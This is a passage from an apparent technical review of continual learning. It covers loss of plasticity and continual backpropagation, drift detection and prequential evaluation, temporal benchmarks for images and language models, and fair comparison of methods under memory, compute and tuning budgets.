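The third experiment used a simulated ant-like robot that earns reward for moving forwards. Every 2 million steps, the experimenters changed the friction between its feet and the floor. The agent learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. It walked well until the first change and did worse after each later one. When the friction never changed, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Experiments on this robot typically stop at 3 million steps. Dohare and colleagues think performance collapsed because the agent both forgot a good way of walking and could not learn one again.

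### What changes inside the network

A network on its 2,000th task differs from a new one only in its weights, so Dohare and colleagues looked for useful properties that random initial weights have and that training destroys. They trained networks on 800 versions of Permuted MNIST, showing each image once, and found three changes that accompanied the decline in the networks' ability to learn.

Some hidden units stopped responding. A hidden unit sums its weighted inputs and passes the result through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. If the sum is negative for every example, the gradient through the unit is also zero, so training cannot change its incoming weights. At one step size, up to a quarter of the units became inactive this way.

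The weights also grew steadily. Large weights can make the loss surface poorly conditioned, meaning much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A step size of 0.01 removes all the error in the steep direction in one step, but only 1% of the remaining error in the shallow direction per step, so removing 90% of it takes about 230 steps. A larger step size would overshoot in the steep direction.

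Finally, the units became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank of a layer's outputs,

erank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of the outputs' total strength that lies along the k-th independent direction. Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2, so most of the units add almost nothing.

All this evidence is correlational, and Lyle and colleagues found that the correlations are unreliable. They trained 128 reinforcement-learning agents on simple image tasks and regularly tested how well each could fit new random targets. Weight size, the rank of the weights, the rank of the features and the share of inactive units each correlated with higher plasticity in some settings and lower in others. Dohare and colleagues similarly found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, left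 all three measures about the same as ordinary training did, yet the network lost more plasticity.

Lyle and colleagues think the curvature of the loss surface is a better explanation. In their tests, older networks reduced the loss more slowly rather than getting stuck at a high value. They also compared gradient descent with a random walk that started from the same weights and took steps of the same size. The sharpest curvature grew much faster under gradient descent, so the damage depends on the direction of the updates as well as on how far the weights move. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that most useful directions of curvature vanish at the start of a new task, before the network fails to learn it.

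The explanations may be compatible. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki et al. (2026) show mathematically that both inactive and duplicated units can trap gradient descent. For example, two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so ordinary training never separates them. They also argue that the compression that helps a network generalise on fixed data pushes it towards these traps.

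The optimiser can also reduce a network's ability to learn. Adam, the usual choice for large networks, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. With the default settings, the second average changes more slowly. When a task changes and the gradient jumps, Adam divides a large number by a small one and takes a very large step, which can kill most of the units. Making the two averages change at the same rate considerably improved the simulated ant's performance, but it still declined.

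### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is to keep supplying the network with new random units. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, does the following in each hidden layer after every ordinary gradient step:

1. It adds 1 to each unit's age and updates the unit's utility, u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if the next layer hardly uses it.
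2. It counts the mature units, those older than a set number of updates, multiplies the count by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total exceeds 1, it resets the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the total. The reset unit gets new random incoming weights, outgoing weights of zero, and an age and utility of zero.

The zero outgoing weights keep the new unit from changing the network's output. They also give it the lowest possible utility, so without the age limit the algorithm would immediately reset it again. Resets are rare. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last hidden layer had 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001, so one unit was reset about every 200 updates.

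The method removed the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and gave the best results on the ImageNet tasks. Combined with a weak penalty on large weights, it also kept the ant walking with little or no decline. Its main advantage over starting again with a new network is speed. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, its final accuracy was only slightly better than a new network's, but it reached that accuracy in about 10 passes over the data instead of 125.

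### Weight decay, noise and normalisation

Simpler methods also helped in some of these experiments.

| Method | What it does | Results of Dohare and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty (a form of weight decay) | Pulls all weights towards zero | Still improving after 5,000 ImageNet tasks; only a partial remedy on Permuted MNIST |
| Shrink-and-perturb | Shrinks all weights and adds random noise | Almost no loss on Permuted MNIST; a partial remedy on CIFAR-100 |
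| Online normalisation | Rescales each layer's outputs | Better than ordinary training at first, worse later |
| Continual backpropagation | Resets little-used units | No decline on Permuted MNIST or CIFAR-100 |

The L2 penalty and shrink-and-perturb worked only within a narrow range of settings and made the problem worse outside it. For the ant, an L2 penalty strong enough to prevent the decline also kept the agent from finding better ways to walk. Adding continual backpropagation allowed the penalty to be ten times weaker.

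Lyle and colleagues found layer normalisation among the most effective remedies, and adding it improved an agent's scores across 57 Atari games. This seems to contradict Dohare and colleagues' result for normalisation, but both may be right. Lyle and colleagues tested a different kind of normalisation, on different problems and over shorter training, and Dohare and colleagues' normalised network also did better at first.

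Continual backpropagation, which resets units, also has weaknesses. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, found that resetting individual weights worked better than resetting units in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation. They scored each weight by its size, or by its size times its gradient, and reset the lowest-scoring ones. On vision transformers, neither approach had much success until they also modified the layer normalisation, and even then resetting weights did not fully preserve the ability to learn.

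In *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Farias and Jozefiak (2025) instead reset a unit when its firing rate appears to have dropped to zero. They report that this performs better than rival methods and needs less tuning. It is hard to say which method is best because the methods' inventors ran most of these comparisons.

### Abrupt and gradual change

Liu and Mou argue that the usual experiments exaggerate the problem because their tasks change all at once. In one test, a network memorised random labels for MNIST images, and each new task assigned new labels. Its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When they faded the old labels into the new ones in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Steps of 50% helped only partly. They explain that a small change in the task moves the low point of the loss surface only slightly, so the current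 weights stay near it, while a sudden change can leave them in a poor region.

Abrupt changes are only part of the cause. Dohare and colleagues also ran a regression problem in which a single input bit flipped at a time. The error eventually rose with all six activation functions they tried, although the network had only five hidden units. The ability to learn has also declined in language models without any change of task.

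### Language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding word embeddings. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

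At first, most of the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at it. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The decline began at roughly task

T = 0.000013 · P^0.827,

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with seven billion, after about 9 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare this with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, in which one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pre-training, while seven-billion-parameter models showed no consistent harm at 2 trillion. The match is encouraging, but the larger prediction is for a model 22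 times the size of any they trained.

The three smallest models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. As in Lyle and colleagues' experiments, no internal measure reliably tracked the problem. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, yet the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity without any increase in inactive units after the fifth cycle.

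The effects were small, however. Before its decline, the largest model had improved on its first Vietnamese score by only a little over 1.5%. That first score came from a model that had already read 40 billion tokens, so the experiment shows that very long pre-training can be worse than shorter pre-training, but not that the model learns Vietnamese worse than a new network would.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger weight decay during pre-training makes models of up to four billion parameters easier to fine-tune. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter had the lowest pre-training loss at the usual setting of 0.1, but did best on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning when pre-trained at 0.3. A team that chooses settings by pre-training loss alone can end up with a less adaptable model. Han and colleagues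 fine-tuned each model only once, so their results do not show whether stronger weight decay would prevent a decline over many rounds of learning.

### Could the same idea cure forgetting?

The published evidence does not yet support Sutton's claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The claim appears in Sequoia Capital's summary of its 2026 interview with Sutton and Javed. In the *Nature* paper, Sutton and his coauthors acknowledge that the algorithm "in its current form does not tackle the forgetting problem". Their experiments could not have tested the claim either, because the ImageNet tasks rarely repeated and the CIFAR-100 network kept training on its old classes.

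The algorithm could make forgetting worse. Its utility score depends on current data, so if a network has learned to recognise birds and is then trained only on lorries, the units it needs for birds may score low and be reset. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term score that accounts for past usefulness. This would stop the resets from erasing old skills, but ordinary gradient steps would still change the weights that old and new tasks share. Preventing forgetting would require restricting those steps too.

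Language models often retain facts that they can no longer recall, which gives some reason for optimism. But this retention is not a result of continual backpropagation, which has not fully solved the loss of plasticity in vision transformers. Sutton's claim is best treated as a hypothesis about a future algorithm.

### How to test for it

Most continual-learning benchmarks, including Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, have too few tasks to reveal loss of the ability to learn. If Dohare and colleagues had stopped at 40 classes, they would have concluded that earlier training only helps. An evaluator needs hundreds or thousands of tasks, or at least enough training for performance to peak and start falling.

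At several points in the sequence, the evaluator should also train a new network on the current task as a control, using the same architecture, data and number of steps as the continual learner. Like the reference model used to measure intransigence, this control accounts for the difficulty of each task. If training many controls takes too much computation, the evaluator can instead use tasks of equal difficulty or, as in the Vietnamese experiment, train a copy of the model on the same held-out task each time.

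A newly initialised network is a weak baseline for a pretrained model, so the evaluator should also compare the model with its own earlier checkpoints. Learning curves matter as well as final scores, because a model that learns more slowly can still reach the same score if it trains for long enough. Resetting the optimiser before each test separates damage to the weights from the effects of outdated gradient averages. Repeating the sequence with gradual transitions would show how much of the lost learning ability depends on sudden changes between tasks.

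## Drift: when the data or the right answers change

Drift is a change over time in the data or in the right answers. Forgetting and loss of plasticity are changes inside a network, but drift can make a network perform worse even when the network itself stays the same. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) cites a model that estimated the spread of influenza from people's internet searches. It did remarkably well in 2008, but in 2013 the same model predicted double the true incidence.

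### What can change

Let x be an input and y its right answer. The probability of meeting the pair splits into two factors,

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

where P(x) is how often the input occurs and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is to be right for it. Either factor can change, and so can P(y), which is how common each answer is overall.

- **The inputs, P(x).** An app that names garden plants receives photographs of leaves in summer and bare twigs in winter. The plants keep their names, but the app has to recognise them from unfamiliar images.
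- **The right answer for a given input, P(y | x).** Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *TemporalWiki*, give the question of which coronavirus variant is dominant. The answer was Delta in the autumn of 2021 and Omicron near the end of the year.
- **How common each answer is, P(y).** In winter a larger share of a doctor's patients have flu, although flu causes the same symptoms as before.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls these covariate shift, concept drift and prior probability shift, but *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y).

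The three changes also overlap. Suppose 80% of flu patients have a fever and 10% of other patients do. If 5% of all patients have flu, a patient with a fever has it with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 30%. If 30% of patients have flu, that probability rises to 77%. The best answer for a feverish patient has changed, although the disease has not. A developer who knows the new share of flu can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. This kind of correction isn't possible when Omicron replaces Delta, because the old data doesn't contain the new answer.

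Drift also varies in timing. A new tax rate takes effect overnight (sudden drift), fashions change over years (gradual drift), and seasons return (recurring drift). After a sudden and permanent change, old examples of the affected cases mislead the learner. If the change recurs, a system that deleted last winter's data has to relearn winter patterns.

### Drift in the world and in the model

People also use "model drift" for changes in a model's own behaviour. A model with frozen weights should keep the same score on a fixed test, so if its accuracy on live data falls, the cause lies in the data. With a continual learner, both the data and the model change, so an engineer needs a frozen copy of the old model to separate the two effects.

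Suppose the frozen copy scores 90% on data from January and 80% on data from June, while the updated model scores 84% and 88%. The frozen copy scores 10 points lower on the June data because the world changed. The updates raised the June score by 8 points and lowered the January score by 6. That 6-point drop may be forgetting, or some of January's answers may have since become wrong.

Customers of a hosted language model can use the same check. If the supplier replaces the model without changing its name, the answers can change even though the questions and the world have not. Customers can detect this by repeating a fixed set of questions whose correct answers stay the same.

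### Detecting drift

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, monitors a model's errors. If the data are stable, a learning model's error rate should fall or stay level, so a clear rise suggests drift. DDM works as follows:

1. When the right answer to prediction i arrives, it updates the error rate pᵢ and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).
2. It records the values p_min and s_min from the point where pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest.
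3. If pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min, it gives a warning and starts storing examples.
4. If pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 3s_min, it declares drift. The system then trains a new model on the examples stored since the warning, and the counts start again from zero.

Suppose a spam filter has made 100 errors in 1,000 predictions and this is its best point so far. Then p_min is 0.10 and s_min is about 0.0095, which puts the warning level at 0.119 and the drift level at 0.128. If a new kind of spam raises the error rate to 30%, DDM will typically give a warning after about 50 more messages and declare drift after about 100. If the error rate rises only to 12%, DDM will probably give a warning but never declare drift, because the overall error rate cannot climb far enough.

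Lower thresholds would catch the smaller rise but cause more false alarms. DDM checks its thresholds after every prediction, so the error rate has many opportunities to cross them by chance, and each false alarm replaces a good model with one trained on very few examples. A long stable history also slows the detector. After 10,000 predictions at the same 10% error rate, it would need about 300 messages instead of 100 to detect the new spam. ADWIN, another common detector, avoids this by keeping a window of recent results and dropping the older part when its average differs from the newer part's by more than chance would explain.

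Both detectors require labels that show which predictions were wrong. A bank may learn only weeks later that a payment was fraudulent, and it may never learn whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent. *When Does Oversampling Help?* points out that learners built for drifting streams usually assume that labels arrive immediately. If labels take a month and fraudsters change their methods every three weeks, the alarm comes after they have abandoned the method that triggered it. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, scoring only the examples whose labels have arrived introduces a further bias, because those examples may not be typical.

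A detector that monitors only the inputs does not have to wait for the right answers. But it will raise alarms about harmless changes, and it will miss a change in the right answers if people keep asking the same questions.

### Testing before training

In a stream, every new example can serve first as a test and then as training data. This is prequential evaluation, an idea that the statistician Philip Dawid introduced in 1984. The model predicts the answer, the evaluator records a score aₜ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and only then does the model train on the example. The simplest summary is the running average

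Aₜ = ((t − 1) · Aₜ₋₁ + aₜ) / t.

This average responds slowly because it gives the first result as much weight as the latest. A discounted version multiplies all earlier results by a factor α, slightly below 1, at every step:

Sₜ = aₜ + α · Sₜ₋₁, Nₜ = 1 + α · Nₜ₋₁, Aₜ = Sₜ / Nₜ,

with S and N starting at zero. Suppose a model gets 90% of its first 1,000 examples right and then, after a sudden change, gets the next 100 all wrong. The plain average is still 82%. With α = 0.99, which gives the average a memory of roughly 100 examples, the discounted version has dropped to 33%.

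A flaw in the stream can inflate the score under either formula. If neighbouring examples tend to share a label, a program can score well by repeating the previous example's label.

The best-known case is CLOC, a stream of 39 million Flickr photographs that Cai, Sener and Koltun (2021) put in chronological order in *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts*. The photographs come from a collection uploaded between 2004 and 2014. The model has to predict which of about 700 regions each photograph shows before it trains on the right answer. Cai, Sener and Koltun reported that learning quickly from new photographs conflicted with retaining what the model had learned from old ones. They also noted that a program that never sees the images can do surprisingly well.

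Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, examined how much this flaw distorts the results. They ran tests on CLOC and on CGLM, a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes. Their "blind classifier" predicts the most common label among the last few examples. They also built a learner to exploit the flaw, which trains only its last layer and only on the most recent images. For comparison, a third learner trains its whole network on random images from everything seen so far. Retention in the table is the final model's accuracy on unseen test images from the whole stream.

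| % correct | CGLM, next images | CGLM, retention | CLOC, next images | CLOC, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind classifier | 50 | – | 17 | – |
| Last layer, recent images only | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Whole network, random past images | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

On CGLM, the blind classifier scored 50% using only the previous label, while random guessing scores 0.01%. This is probably because people upload several photographs of one place together. The learner with the highest prequential score had forgotten nearly everything, so it ranked first by overfitting to the latest upload.

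Hammoud and colleagues propose near-future accuracy as a correction. They test the model on an image S steps further on instead of the very next one, so the score becomes

aₜ = 1 if the model at time t is right about example t + 1 + S, and 0 otherwise.

S is the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, which was 256 images on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC. A longer gap would let real drift affect the measurement. On this test, the scores of learners that used only recent images dropped sharply, while learners that trained on random past images scored about the same as before and now ranked higher. Methods that retained more also adapted better, which suggests that much of the reported conflict between retention and adaptation came from the earlier metric.

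Their experiments, however, let every learner store the whole stream, an advantage that many systems lack. Correlation between neighbours can also be useful. If an app sorts a tourist's photographs as they arrive, the place shown in the last photograph helps predict the place in the next. In that case, the blind classifier is a baseline that the model has to beat, and near-future accuracy separately measures whether the model has learned to recognise places.

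### Photographs and records in order of time

In *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) used the same Flickr collection to measure slower changes. They split 7.8 million photographs from 2004 to 2014 into 11 consecutive periods. For each of ten periods, they assembled 3,300 labelled images of ten subjects whose appearance changed over the decade, such as computers, cameras and cosplay, plus a background class. An image-and-text model proposed the labels, which paid workers then checked.

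The usual protocol trains and tests on images from the same period. Lin and colleagues recommend a streaming protocol, which tests the model on all the images from the next period before training on them. The best network trained from scratch scored 77.8% under the usual protocol but 75.7% under the streaming one. A model trained only on the first labelled period scored 90% on that period but 82% on the last.

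The streaming protocol makes up for part of this loss because it doesn't set aside 30% of each period for tests. With all the labels available for training, the same method reached 78.8% on the next period. Favouring recent images in the replay store raised next-period accuracy from 71.6% to 77.2% for a network trained from scratch. The largest gain came from pre-training and had little to do with drift. Almost every method reached 89% or more when it trained a single layer on top of features learned from 700,000 unlabelled photographs. Papers such as *DuoCL* (2026) still use CLEAR and CLOC, and a high score on CLEAR may come more from the pre-trained features than from the learning method.

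Wild-Time covers a wider range of data. Its main protocol trains a model on everything before a chosen date and tests it on everything after. A second protocol updates the model at each time step and tests it on the next few steps. The table shows the results of ordinary training under the main protocol. "Same years" means unseen examples from the training years.

| Task | Data from | Same years | Later years |
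|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from US school yearbook portraits | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| News category from a headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Research field from a paper's title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

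All figures are the percentage of correct predictions except the AUC, which is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the six drops in the table average about 12 points, or 15% of the starting score.

None of the 12 alternatives tested was consistently better than ordinary training. Training on the periods in order helped on research papers, probably because it biases the model towards the most recent data. Plain fine-tuning scored 50.3% on later years of that dataset. On predicting deaths in hospital, fine-tuning scored 63.4, almost 10 points below ordinary training. The main protocol is also a limited test of continual learning, because the model stops updating on the split date. It shows how quickly a frozen model goes out of date, which is the reason for updating it.

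### Keeping a language model's facts current

A language model trained on last year's text has to learn new facts without forgetting those that are still true. Jang and colleagues built TemporalWiki to measure learning and retention separately. They compared monthly snapshots of English Wikipedia from August to December 2021 and extracted the new and altered sentences. Each month's changes totaled about 350 million tokens, compared with 4.6 billion for the full encyclopedia. For testing, they sorted facts from the linked database Wikidata into changed and unchanged.

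They updated GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) once a month. The table gives its perplexity on facts from the last interval, November to December. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model assigns to each token, so lower is better.

| Monthly update | Hours per update | Unchanged facts | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after August | 0 | 357 | 452 |
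| Full snapshot | 24 | 381 | 435 |
| Changes only | 2.5 | 392 | 365 |
| Changes, with replay of August's text | 6 | 314 | 323 |
| Changes, with adapters on a frozen model | 2 | 334 | 375 |

Training on the changes alone taught the model the changed facts better than training on the full snapshot did, but it damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts. Replay and adapters removed that damage. Jang and colleagues report that adapters needed one-twelfth of the computation of continued training on full snapshots. That comparison doesn't show how any of these updates compares with retraining from scratch.

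The perplexities are high because the test items are bare strings of subject, relation and object instead of natural sentences. Wikipedia edits also don't always reflect changes in the world, since editors often add facts that have been true for years. The "changed" group mixes such additions with real replacements.

### Continued training against retraining

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, made the missing comparison on a much larger scale. They used 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then updated it on each later snapshot in turn. After each update, they could test it on unseen pages from every month, past and future. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, each on all the data up to a different cutoff date, with the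 cutoffs roughly two years apart.

The best continual method used half of each month's training to replay data from older months, and it gradually lowered the learning rate over the years. It trained on 440 billion tokens in total, while the seven retrained models together used 1.16 trillion, 2.6 times as many. The two approaches performed almost equally well on past months, but the continual model did better on the current month because a model retrained every two years is often out of date.

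The saving depends on how many models the operator needs. The last of the seven models trained from scratch used about 220 billion tokens, half as many as the whole continual run, and scored slightly higher on a set of 22 general tasks (50.6 against 49.3). Someone who needs only the final model would do better to train it once from scratch. The advantage of continued training is that it supplies a current model every month.

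The value of replay also varied by subject. The next table compares training only on new data with using half the training for replay, both without the gradual lowering of the learning rate. Each figure is the logarithm of the model's perplexity minus the logarithm of the last retrained model's perplexity, averaged over tests from the same date as the model. Lower is better, and 0.07 means a perplexity about 7% higher than the retrained model's.

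| Test material | New data only | Half replay | Retrained every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.037 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.028 |
| Manual of NumPy, an older code library | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Stack Overflow programming answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.056 |
| Manual of PyTorch, a newer code library | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.057 |

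Replay helped with mathematics and NumPy, where the older snapshots hold much of the useful material. It worsened results on Stack Overflow and PyTorch. PyTorch appeared in 2016, so replaying pages from 2013 to 2015 takes training time away from the only pages that mention it. On general web pages, replay slightly worsened results for the current month but prevented heavy forgetting of earlier ones. No single proportion of old data was best for everything, and Li and colleagues suggest methods that adjust it during training.

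Deliberate replay may matter less when new web data already contain old pages. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models (one to eight billion parameters) on educational web pages collected after each model's original data ended. Only 30–40% of the addresses in each snapshot were new, and the rest had been visited before. On questions drawn from daily news, five of the six models improved on events after the cut-off, and five improved on events before it.

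These averages hide many changes in individual answers. On true-or-false questions about earlier events, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model changed 26.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 8.2% and 8.5%, so its accuracy barely changed. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that guesses will often switch between true and false.

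Other work tests drift on shorter timescales. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) presents a long text with changing facts in pieces of 2,000 tokens and asks the same questions after each piece. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) applies the idea of drift to benchmarks. A score from last year is a forecast of how a model will do now, so a team that picks its model by old scores may pick the wrong one.

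### When the old answer is wrong

Standard measures of forgetting assume that the answers in an old test stay right. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test correctly, and then the right answers to ten of them change. If the model learns the ten new answers and keeps the other 90, its score on the old test falls from 100% to 90%, which counts as forgetting of 0.10. A model that kept giving the ten outdated answers would still score 100% and show no forgetting.

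Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, trace the problem to the use of joint training as the ideal. Joint training minimises the average loss over all past tasks, which makes sense if future tasks will resemble them. If the world changes permanently, the average gives weight to conditions that will never return. They would judge a learner by its average error on the next observation throughout its life, as prequential evaluation does.

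By that standard, whether memory helps depends partly on how long each task lasts. Old knowledge gives a learner a head start on a new task, but continuing to fit old tasks that conflict with the new one adds a small error at every step. If the head start saves 50 units of error in total and the conflict adds 0.1 per step, retention reduces total error only when the task lasts fewer than 500 steps. Lanzillota and colleagues found that when tasks drift steadily, a learner that remembers only a window of recent tasks can beat both full retention and starting afresh. They limit the argument to real-time performance and accept joint training as the standard where memory matters for other reasons.

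Such reasons are common. A programmer who maintains old software needs the manual for an old version of PyTorch. An agent whose company has moved to a new database should drop the old table names but keep its knowledge of how to write a query. Lin and colleagues' streaming protocol cannot be used to check either case, because it trains on each period's test images. They accept this, arguing that an outdated task may matter less than the current one.

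Evaluators can instead sort the old test questions by whether their answers still hold. Losing an answer that still holds is forgetting, but if a new answer has replaced it, the model should give the new one and stop giving the old one. TemporalWiki separates changed facts from unchanged ones, but it measures only how well the model predicts the new fact, so a model that assigns Delta and Omicron equal probability could still do well. Jang and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't cover facts that editors deleted.

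Some questions can only be scored relative to a date because their answers change. After the winter of 2021, a model should no longer answer "Delta" when asked which COVID-19 variant is dominant, but it should still answer "Delta" when asked which was dominant in October 2021. A test with both questions can distinguish a model that has learned the new answer and kept the old one from a model that has overwritten the old one.

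## What makes a comparison of methods fair

Even a well-chosen measure gives a misleading ranking if one method stored more data, trained for longer or had its settings tuned on the test data. Papers on continual learning usually control only some of these conditions. Several groups have controlled the rest, and the rankings often changed.

### Memory

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020), in *GDumb*, asked how much of the accuracy of replay methods comes simply from having stored examples. Their method, also called GDumb, has room for k examples and works in two steps:

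1. When a new example arrives and t classes have appeared so far, GDumb stores it only if its class has fewer than k/t examples in memory. If the memory is full, it first deletes a random example from the largest class.
2. When someone wants predictions, GDumb trains a new network from random weights on the stored examples alone.

The table compares the accuracy of GDumb and two kinds of replay on class-incremental CIFAR-10, with two classes per task. MIR replays the stored examples whose loss the next update would raise most.

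| Stored images | Ordinary replay, % | MIR, % | GDumb, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 28 | 30 | 35 |
| 500 | 33 | 40 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 48 | 61 |

GDumb beat specialised methods in almost all of the experiments, including some in settings for which those methods were designed. But the comparison favours GDumb in one respect. On CIFAR-10, the other methods had to learn from each example as it arrived, while GDumb could make repeated passes over its memory. A hundred passes over 1,000 stored images amount to 100,000 image presentations, twice as many as one pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. GDumb is also impractical to use, because it has to retrain from scratch whenever the memory has changed and someone wants an up-to-date answer. It is still a useful baseline. If a replay method with the same memory and at least as much computation scores lower than GDumb, it has gained nothing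 from the data it saw but did not keep.

Counting stored images is also too crude, because many methods store something else. EWC stores no images, but it keeps two extra numbers per weight. For a residual network with 11 million weights, these take up about 90 megabytes, enough for 29,000 CIFAR images at about 3 kilobytes each. In *LibContinual*, a software library that runs 19 methods under common conditions, Li and colleagues convert everything a method stores into megabytes. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 megabytes to 91% with 100. But 100 megabytes would hold about 32,000 of the 50,000 training images, so the higher score is close to what ordinary training on most of the data would give.

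Methods built on pretrained models gained much less from extra memory. L2P used over 440 megabytes and still scored lower on every dataset than its successor CODA-Prompt, which used less than 4% of that. RanPAC, which classifies an image by comparing its pretrained features with those of each class, improved by only 1.2 points on one dataset when its memory grew from 16 to 439 megabytes. But the memory budget leaves out the main network, and the vision transformer these methods use takes up roughly 340 megabytes. The budget therefore works best for comparing methods that share a network.

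### Computation

Continual learning studies usually limit how much past data a learner can store. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) instead let learners keep all past data but fixed the amount of computation for each step of the stream. They used the CGLM landmark photographs and a 2,000-class extension of ImageNet. The baseline trained on examples drawn at random from everything stored.

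No method beat this baseline. More sophisticated ways of choosing stored examples, several forms of distillation, and fine-tuning only part of the network all lost whatever advantage they had shown in earlier papers. The result held for streams of 20 to 200 steps and for several budgets.

A compute budget matters because some methods need more computation per training step. A backward pass through a network takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step takes about as much as three forward passes. A distillation step takes about as much as four, because the old model also has to process each image. On a fixed budget, distillation therefore gets about a quarter fewer steps, and its benefit has to outweigh the lost training. Choosing examples by their loss also adds computation, since the network must process many candidates that it then doesn't train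 on.

Kanan, who co-organised an October 2025 seminar on continual learning at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, holds that "storage is cheap, data is abundant, compute is precious". According to the seminar's report, *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era* (Kanan, Mundt and colleagues), he would aim to maximise retained ability and forward transfer per unit of computation rather than minimise forgetting. This is sensible for a company that owns its data archive. Research with tight memory limits is still relevant where privacy rules forbid keeping old data, provided the researchers explain what the limit represents.

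The number of passes over each task's data is also part of the computation, and most class-incremental papers allow many. Li and colleagues tested their 19 methods with a single pass in batches of ten. On CIFAR-100, RanPAC's final accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 91.8% in ordinary training, and L2P's was 79.1%, compared with 82.9%. iCaRL, which starts from random weights, fell from 63.7% to 19.7% in accuracy averaged over all stages, although its two runs may also have differed in memory size. Li and colleagues attribute large drops like this mainly to networks that never fitted the data. A low single-pass score is a reason to reject a method only if the application sees its data once. A shop that receives a folder of product photographs, for example, can train on them many times.

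### Tuning

Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or the strength of EWC's penalty. Researchers usually run a method through the whole task sequence with many settings, keep the best ones and report the score on that same sequence. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, object that nobody could do this in practice, because the later tasks have not arrived when they must choose the settings. They also list well-known papers that tuned directly on the test data.

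They propose a protocol with two phases:

1. On one dataset, try 30 random combinations of settings, each on five class orders. Keep the combination with the best harmonic mean of final accuracy and accuracy averaged over all stages.
2. On a second dataset, with the same number of tasks and classes per task, train with those settings on five class orders. Report only these scores.

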